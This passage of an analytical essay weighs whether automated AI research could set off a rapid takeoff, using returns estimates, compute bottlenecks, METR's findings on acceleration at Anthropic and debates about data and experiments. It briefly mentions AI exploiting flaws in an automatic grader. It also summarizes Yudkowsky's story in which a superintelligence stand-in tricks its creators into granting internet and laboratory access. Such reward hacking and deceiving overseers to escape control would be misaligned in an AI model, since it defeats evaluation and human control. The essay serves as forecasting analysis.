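A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of roughly 1.3 to 2, although total staff is a poor measure of research staff.

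This method is seriously flawed because it credits researchers with all of the progress, although they also had much more compute for experiments every year. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would grow while compute stayed fixed. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill correct for this in a 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by attributing about two-thirds of research output to compute and one-third to labor. On their figures, r is about 1 when both inputs grow together. If only labor grows, the effective returns fall to about a third of that, which is far too low for a runaway.

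The correction matters more than the uncertainty about doubling times. But the two-thirds figure assumes that labor and compute always contribute in the same proportions, so that doubling the number of researchers helps as much when compute is scarce as when it is plentiful. The real relationship might make runaway AI research easier than this assumption implies, or much harder.

### Compute as a bottleneck

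A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow. Experiments might be one, because many ideas for improving AI look good but fail when somebody trains a model with them. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and learn more from small models.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labor and compute is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could already set off an explosion,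 which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

They estimated the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests they could substitute compute for labor. The basic version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labor are good substitutes and a software explosion is possible.

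The other version counts experiments at close to the size of the best current models, instead of raw compute. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the models have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace large experiments at all.

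The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

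Much of the disagreement is about whether better algorithms relieve the shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson think they do, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that they don't. Better algorithms also make the best models more capable, so an experiment that keeps up with those models uses as much of the fixed compute as before. Small experiments would avoid this problem if they reliably predicted what happens in large models. If a test at a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. A constant advantage of this kind wouldn't change the conclusion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at learning from small tests would steadily ease the bottleneck.

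There is some evidence that small tests miss a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year but frontier models about 2.5 times. Some improvements evidently help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. AI's ability could then level off until more chips arrived, even if AI researchers discovered excellent methods.

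### How much AI research AI already does

Direct evidence about automated research has become much more plentiful in 2026, but most of it measures programming. In May, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A laboratory could reach that percentage while people still chose every experiment and interpreted every result.

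Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, has tried to infer from this how much research has sped up. If each piece of code still required as much other work as before, an engineer who spent half the day on that other work could only double their output, even if coding became instant. The eightfold rise suggests that other work limits output less strictly, or that much of the extra code has little value. A reader of his analysis favored the second explanation for product work, where faster coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

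Surveys give lower and less reliable figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated in April that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People judge such gains poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk.

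Tests of research skill measure abilities closer to those the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues report several from the laboratories' own publications. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, its 2025 models won half the time and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026. On optimization problems, which involve improving a program's score on a clear measure, AI generally beats people given eight to 40 hours. It still fails most complex debugging problems. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company is unlikely to devote that much compute to tools that don't help.

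These abilities are also improving quickly and getting harder to measure, according to the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can raise research productivity without causing a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large the gain would have to be for progress to sustain its own pace. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points on this scale. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of inputs has come with about one doubling of efficiency (r is about 1). Each 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double effective research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent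 per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with what AI had achieved so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that span, as a survey suggested, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent. That would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needed to be. They think the survey figure is probably too high, so the loop may be even weaker.

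Other published figures change the answer considerably. The table below applies their formula to Anthropic's figure, METR's survey range, and Ho's estimate that overall software efficiency grows tenfold a year. The loop sustains itself once its strength reaches 1.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
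| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the two most favorable figures combined give a strength above 1. All of these strengths would be lower if research inputs now grow faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's spending on coding models suggests they might.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but is more pessimistic, finding that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that corresponds to AI having made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is plausible given how badly people estimate their own gains. Naam's disagreement with the optimists therefore seems to be largely about a measurement that no laboratory has published, and he says the field needs better data.

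The loop can also get stronger or weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But they also expect growth spurts that stall. For example, if two parts of training each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed only falls by about half, because the other part needs as much as before. Other improvements have little room to continue. A program that already gets 50 percent of the possible speed out of a chip can at most become twice as fast.

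Naam's September essay found no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR found one in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

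The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio is suspicious of these results and notes that they appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR's staff, however, saw the redacted material before reaching their conclusion.

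Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR also judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

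METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu, that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments. But laboratories have kept adding compute, so nobody has observed what happens when the number of AI researchers grows while compute stays fixed.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If efficiency used to double every six months and now doubles every three, ten doublings take 30 months unless something speeds them up again. In Burtsev's model, a loop too weak to sustain itself can produce rapid progress, and progress can look ordinary when the loop has just become strong enough. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each generation of AI helps with the next and how much harder the research has become. Cotra's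 extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year, explicitly depends on the acceleration compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar extrapolation seriously but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

Expert opinion was divided well before these results. In a 2025 METR study, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert expects a year or more of rapid progress from AI assistants but no fast takeoff.

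### The slower loops through chips

If better software alone is not enough, AI can also increase the supply of compute. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a software loop, a chip technology loop (better chip designs) and a chip production loop (more factories). The two chip loops are slower, although robots might speed up factory construction. But the added compute would relieve the shortage of experiments as well as add AI researchers.

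In the chip technology loop, designing a better chip for an existing factory is extended engineering (grade 2). Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter hardware generations is harder because it would need manufacturing methods that nobody has invented (grade 3).

Buying chips is a simpler way to get more compute. A company whose AI improves can earn more or attract more investment, and spend the money on chips that are already for sale. Cunningham and colleagues find that the strengths of the software loop and the loops that run through money add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the money loops need to contribute only another 0.44 for progress to accelerate by itself. In Burtsev's model, gains that spread between companies can also let the industry as a whole sustain a loop that no laboratory could sustain alone. This would fit Hanson's picture of widely shared progress better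 than the picture of a single project that leaves everyone else behind.

Combined loops can make an explosion more likely without making it fast, because part of the cycle has to wait for deliveries and construction. Local opposition can add to the delay, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A takeoff that lasted weeks would have to rely on software and on existing chips that the AI's developer could buy or rent. One that lasted two years could also use better chips from existing factories.

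## Whether a takeoff needs a new kind of AI or data from the outside world

The self-improvement loop directly produces only a better AI researcher. The second step of the scenario requires the same system to become better than people at most other things, such as running a company or planning a military campaign. Two writers who expect a fast takeoff disagree about how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that faster progress on today's methods is enough. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that today's methods will never produce such a system, but that a method nobody has discovered will do so almost at once.

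### Speeding up the present trend

Aschenbrenner says his version of recursive self-improvement has "no sci-fi required". AI algorithms have been getting roughly three times as efficient each year, so ten years of progress multiplies efficiency about 100,000-fold. He thinks automated researchers could fit those ten years into one. A leading laboratory has a few hundred researchers, and he calculated that by about 2027 its chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. To fit ten years of progress into one, this millionfold increase in effort would only have to speed up research tenfold. He compares the result to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI as good as the best human researchers.

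The trend itself is well supported, since three independent estimates collected in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026) give similar rates. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027.

It is less clear that better algorithms produced the trend. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the usual figures also include gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes a large fraction of the gains to data, but he relies on experience and offers no detailed evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.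 They tested the period's main innovations on small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added a further factor of less than ten. According to MIT FutureTech's summary of this research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains came from innovations that help more as training compute grows.

Automated researchers with fixed chips and data would therefore have to speed up a trend that more chips and better data partly caused. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence on scale as only weak evidence against extrapolating past progress, and finds that it could support either side of the argument about a software explosion.

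Aschenbrenner has much less evidence for the second step. He expects AI abilities to be uneven, with AI far better than people at coding by the time it matches them at the hardest parts of research. He then assumes that automated researchers will quickly remove whatever still prevents AI from doing other intellectual work, and will also solve robotics. The efficiency trend can't establish this, because it doesn't measure how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields. GPT-4 improved on GPT-2 in many fields at once, but both models had learned from text about all of those fields.

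### A learning method nobody has found

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, so some learning method must make it possible. He expects the method to resemble that of the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which repeats much the same small circuit about 100 million times. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and people invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to find.

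He expects very rapid progress after that. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research and zero to two years of elapsed time. It might even happen within a single training run. This takeoff wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, although self-improvement could shorten it further.

| | Aschenbrenner | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gain | Faster progress on today's methods | An undiscovered learning method |
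| Research effort | About 100 million automated researchers | Up to about 30 person-years |
| Hardware | Tens of millions of chips | Roughly one gaming chip for a human-level AI |
| Length of the takeoff | Months to a few years | Zero to two years |
| What already exists | The efficiency trend and language models | Human brains |
| Main assumption | Automated researchers can extend AI's skill to other fields | The brain's method is simple and cheap to run |

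In Byrnes's account, the second step comes with the first. The superintelligence he describes could learn any subject far faster than a person, though it would not know everything. If it had never come across cryptocurrency, it might spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand the subject more deeply than any human expert.

The brain is proof that such learning is possible, but not that the method is simple, that it would run on a gaming chip, or that it would go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. Byrnes argues for that speed by comparison with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going well beyond it took little extra work. He thinks language models improve more gradually because they mostly imitate people, which gives them ability early but leaves them with less to learn from once they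 reach the limits of human knowledge.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects in a reply to Byrnes that even AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. Earlier chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects the first versions of any new method to be weak and inefficient. Developers would combine them with language models and run them on enormous clusters, and these systems could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Most technologies develop this way, so a takeoff as sudden as Byrnes expects is less likely, though the method he describes is still just as possible.

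To explain why nobody has found the method yet, Byrnes also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. This makes it harder to accept another of his predictions, that language models will help find the new method only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. If AI can help solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, it might also help find a better way to learn, in which case Aschenbrenner's route would lead to Byrnes's.

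### Whether the brain leaves room for sudden gains

Jacob Cannell, an engineer, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that the brain is already too efficient for an AI to surpass it by orders of magnitude within hours or days. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell calculates that the brain performs perhaps 100 trillion synaptic operations a second on ten watts. Cutting the energy a millionfold would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for ordinary circuits to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less, but they would probably be much larger, slower or less tolerant of errors.

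He concludes that the brain is near a Pareto frontier, where a design can't get better in one respect without getting worse in another. This is a weaker claim than saying the brain is near the limits of physics. A good car may be near the frontier for cars even though nothing in physics prevents a faster vehicle.

Cannell argues similarly that vastly better software is unlikely to exist, because AI researchers arrived at much the same solution that evolution did after half a billion years of exploring neural circuits. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Byrnes estimates a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 50 to 5,000 times lower than Cannell's figure.

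Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, an AI could still be far more capable than a brain. Byrnes lists advantages that don't require better efficiency, such as more neurons, higher speed, and copies that share what they learn. A 100-megawatt data center uses as much power as ten million brains, so it could run ten million minds if AI matched the brain's efficiency. AI also has room to improve before it reaches Cannell's frontier. Aschenbrenner points out that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, so AI's data efficiency could improve enormously before it matched the brain's.

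A commenter on Cannell's essay accepts much of his case but still expects software to become about 100 times better over six to 12 months, before hardware limits progress. The commenter expects each generation to be less than twice as good as the last, so a hundredfold gain would take at least seven generations. The first few would take a few months each, so the rest would have to arrive much faster. Cannell's argument is therefore much stronger against a takeoff that lasts days than against one that lasts most of a year.

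### Why people need so little data

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares how much data people and AI models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, which is at least 50,000 times as much. A gap this large could be a sign that models lack the method Byrnes describes.

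*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most of the gap has less mysterious causes. One is that people bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. In one experiment they finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the experimenters disguised its objects. Another is that the brain has far more connections than today's models have adjustable numbers, and larger networks learn more from each example. Patel replies that size can't explain much, because by the standard equation for how language models improve, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

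*Dissolving* also argues that learning from fewer examples usually takes more computing. An AI that practices in its own simulation of a task, for instance, has to run the simulation. The essay estimates that training human-level AI takes at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer chip. In the comments, Byrnes says he bases his low estimate mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does. He adds that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing but doesn't expect them to be exotic. Their exchange gives good reason to think that AI lacks something important about learning, but not much reason to think that the missing part takes little computing.

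### Skills that need practice

Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly lead to superintelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) he argues as follows:

1. AI becomes good at most tasks only by practicing them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
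4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fill the gap.
5. AI can therefore learn most skills only by working throughout the economy, or in parts of it that AI companies rebuild for themselves.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated data center to keep improving on its own tests, so it would appear to approach superintelligence without gaining the same abilities in the outside world.

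To support the first premise, he cites how AI companies improve their models. At Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, an engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects one observed failure. Patel similarly reports that each new skill takes examples from at least hundreds of human experts, and that the industry supplying this training material earns billions of dollars a year. Companies would hardly pay so much if skill in coding and research carried over easily to everything else.

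The second premise depends on the difference between a record of a task and writing about it. Public code is what programmers produce, so a model trained on it learns from the work itself. There is no comparable archive of people raising investment or negotiating with a militia, only commentary and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He makes exceptions for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, because an AI company can use its own models for this work and learn from the results.

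But the leading AI companies sell their models across the economy, and some customers let them learn from the work the models do. The longer it takes to automate AI research, the more data from this work the companies will have when they succeed. The second premise is therefore a better objection to a secret takeoff than to one at a company with millions of customers.

The third premise is true when there is no relevant data at all, but that is rare. For example, a diplomat who has never met a particular militia has still negotiated with other people. Suppose a better method cut the number of attempts an AI needs to learn a task from 10,000 to ten. Learning the task would then take ten days if each attempt takes a day, or ten years if each takes a year. Better learning methods could let an AI learn from a short period of practice instead of a long deployment across the economy, though it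 would still need the outside world.

Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. One is that an AI can't judge its progress at a task it knows only through a test. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on SWE-Bench, a test of how well AI repairs software. Such a grader still provides some information, but an AI that trains against it for long enough may mostly learn to exploit its mistakes.

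Reed's other reason, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that nobody can simulate what customers or voters will choose, because the information doesn't exist until they choose. This is convincing for companies and election campaigns, but much less so for designing an electronic circuit, whose behavior doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Human rivals can't foresee a market either, so an AI only has to guess better than they do, although they start with years of experience that the AI lacks.

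The objection Reed most needs to answer is that an AI could be capable of continual learning, the ability to keep learning while working. Such an AI could leave the data center knowing little about most jobs and master each one as it came up. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop a method for continual learning in isolation, because they would lack a varied set of real problems for comparing candidate methods.

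This seems too strong. A laboratory could remove all the chemistry or chess from a model's training data and measure how quickly different methods learned the missing subject. Such tests would cover only subjects with good records, so they might favor methods that fail on other subjects, but they would measure learning and not just knowledge. A commenter on Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI that quickly builds the contents of a document into a language model. This is some progress, though absorbing a document is still much less than learning a profession.

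### How far ability carries over

Some evidence suggests that artificial practice helps with real tasks. *Dissolving* describes a 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who first trained a language model on grids of cells that changed according to random rules, with no language in them. The model then learned text, mathematics and code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. The grids were better preparation than ten times as much ordinary web text. This counts against the broadest version of Reed's fourth premise, but the model still had to be trained on real text afterwards.

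Evidence from the newest models is mixed. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length. One change in training therefore seems to have helped in several ways. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score in September, led on mathematics tests but not on software engineering. A lead in one field therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in the other, even though computers can check answers in both, but a model can be excellent at software without being the best.

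Anthropic's newest models are better evidence of useful breadth because they have done work in both physics and electronics, but their developers had trained them on material from many fields. Reed's claim is about AI that improves without new data from outside. In a direct test, automated researchers would improve a model using only the laboratory's own data, and outsiders would then judge the model's results on unfamiliar jobs. No published experiment has done this on a large scale.

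### When the second step becomes speculative

Broadly superhuman AI is extended engineering (grade 2) if developers can build it by collecting examples and feedback in one field after another. They already know how to collect these, but doing so may take years. A takeoff within months would have to rely on data collected beforehand, on fields where practice is quick and results are easy to check, or on skills that carry over from those fields to the rest.

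The step becomes grade 3 if an isolated system has to master fields where it has no records or feedback, because nobody knows how to build an AI that could do this. Byrnes's learning method is also grade 3, even though he expects it to run on chips already on sale. Aschenbrenner's account is closer to grade 2, but it becomes grade 3 if automated researchers have to invent a new way of learning to overcome AI's remaining weaknesses. His "no sci-fi" description fits the automation of AI research better than it fits the spread of ability to everything else.

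A grade 3 method may still arrive soon. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes leading researchers working on alternatives to today's approach. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait for the next big advance from the time since the last one, using the rule of thumb that something which has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. This gives a 25 percent chance of another advance as important as today's language models within about three years, or one as important as deep learning within about five. Byrnes guesses that his own method will take five to 25 years. A commenter on his essay sees no good reason to expect it even within ten, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm.

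Alexander adds that a new method would start with a hardware overhang, because it could use the data centers that companies have already built for the old one. It could then learn quickly wherever it had plenty of examples. Elsewhere, its progress would depend on how many attempts it needed and how long each took.

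## How far thinking can replace experiments

An AI that learns quickly still needs something to learn from, and new technology often depends on facts that nobody has recorded. Designing a drug, for example, requires knowing what it will do inside a living cell. If nobody has measured that, the AI has to deduce it or wait for an experiment, in which the cells will grow at their usual rate even if the AI thinks a thousand times faster than people.

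### Physics from a few images

Yudkowsky expects that a great deal can be worked out by deduction. In *That Alien Message*, a story he published in 2008, the stars start to flicker, transmitting one bit per second. The people on Earth have an average IQ of 140, and many of them work on the signal. It stops after about four million bits, and a similar one arrives every ten years. Physicists infer from the first signal that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The second supports this and gives them a first idea of how the objects move. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

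The senders are slow and rather stupid aliens who seem to be running Earth's universe as a computer simulation. People learn to talk to the aliens, trick them into granting internet access, and get alien laboratories to make the parts of molecular machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens, who never notice. The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for the people who built it.

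Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that each bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty bits that each rule out half are enough to single out one possibility among a million, and a webcam image contains millions of bits.

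The plot supports a weaker claim than the one about the webcam. Before the humans design any machines, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens did. They still rely on those experiments, and they also need the aliens' laboratories.

### What the apple can show

The computational physicist titotal examined the webcam claim in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. He agrees that an AI could learn a lot from the first few frames, including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. After that, each frame adds less, so the 21st frame of a falling apple contains almost nothing new.

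More frames of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they don't contain the evidence for a theory of gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a meter apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 18th century, but he needed a specially built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

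To explain the apple's fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that an object off camera is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Relativity would be even harder to infer, because its predictions for an apple falling near the ground differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. Its early support came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the sun.

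titotal then revealed that his example pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory. An AI that had confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, replied that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law for an AI that finds curved spaces as natural as people find flat ones. Such an AI would have no reason to treat Newton's law as the default. titotal answered that relativity looked simple to Einstein because he already knew how light and electromagnetism behave, which three frames don't show.

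Another reader proposed comparing the AI with an ideal reasoner that considers every explanation a computer could run. The laws of physics might fit in a program smaller than a kilobyte, while a video contains megabytes. But a program that explains the video also has to include a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more than a kilobyte. Most of the video's data records details like the color of the apple's skin, and hardly any of it bears on gravity.

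Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity, and he could still be right about that, since a mind that explores all of mathematics will eventually come across the equations. But an engineer has to know which of the possible theories is true.

titotal also points out that a real AI would know vastly more than three frames, so the more relevant gaps are those in the scientific record. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter very well. The missing facts are mostly particular ones, such as which molecules a diseased cell contains or how long a coating lasts in seawater. An AI might calculate some of these from the laws, but it can't calculate what a cell will do without first knowing what is in it.

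### The arithmetic of delay

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

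The same calculation works for any project. Let f be the share of time that goes on physical tests, s the factor by which thinking gets faster, and e the factor by which tests get faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f)/s + f/e)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with five spent on thinking and five on tests. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast and the tests take as long as before, the project still takes just over five years, so it is only about twice as fast. To make the project 100 times as fast, the AI would have to finish it in about five weeks. Thinking would take less than two days, leaving about 35 days for tests, so the AI would have to cut the time spent on tests by a factor of about 53.

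| Share of time spent on tests | Overall speed-up if only thinking gets 1,000 times faster | How much faster tests must get for a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 91 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 percent | 9.9 times | 11 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 53 times |
| 90 percent | 1.1 times | 91 times |

The table assumes the AI would run the same tests as people, which is unlikely. People test more when tests are quick and inexpensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly try out software that doesn't quite work, whereas engineers who build space probes spend years getting everything right before launch. An AI for which thinking takes almost no time or effort would have reason to prepare for every experiment as carefully as those engineers prepare for a launch.

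The delay also depends on how many tests have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project needs 1,000 tests that each take one day. Run one after another, they take almost three years. With enough equipment, they take one day if no test depends on another's result, or ten days if they fall into ten rounds and each round builds on the last. More equipment can't shorten the project further, so the AI would need fewer rounds or a quicker test.

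### Ways to test less

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could reduce the time it spends on experiments. It could find the answer in existing data, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could also build better instruments, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that the AI wouldn't have to wait for people to do the laboratory work. Finally, it could skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true.

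Old data can be very valuable. Biologists had known about the CRISPR bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A better thinker might have saved much of that time.

Running many unreliable tests works if their errors are random, because random errors average out, but not if the tests all share the same error. If a drug cures mice but not people, testing it on another thousand mice won't reveal the problem. Better instruments can bring large gains, but somebody has to develop them with the slower instruments that already exist. Building a radio-controlled bacterium, for example, would itself be a difficult biology project.

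Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers designed for two hypotheses at once by giving the first GPS satellites two clock settings, one that corrected for relativity and one that did not. This was easy with only two possibilities. Ten independent yes-or-no questions would create 1,024 combinations, and a design that covers all of them still fails if the real problem is one that nobody thought of.

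Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planned to spend 15 years and $3 billion on reading human DNA. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and it mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods and equipment. If "most" means more than half, the pace in those two years was at least five times the average over the previous eleven. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they work on it, but weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because the improvements took about a decade to arrive and the whole project ran only about 15 percent faster than planned.

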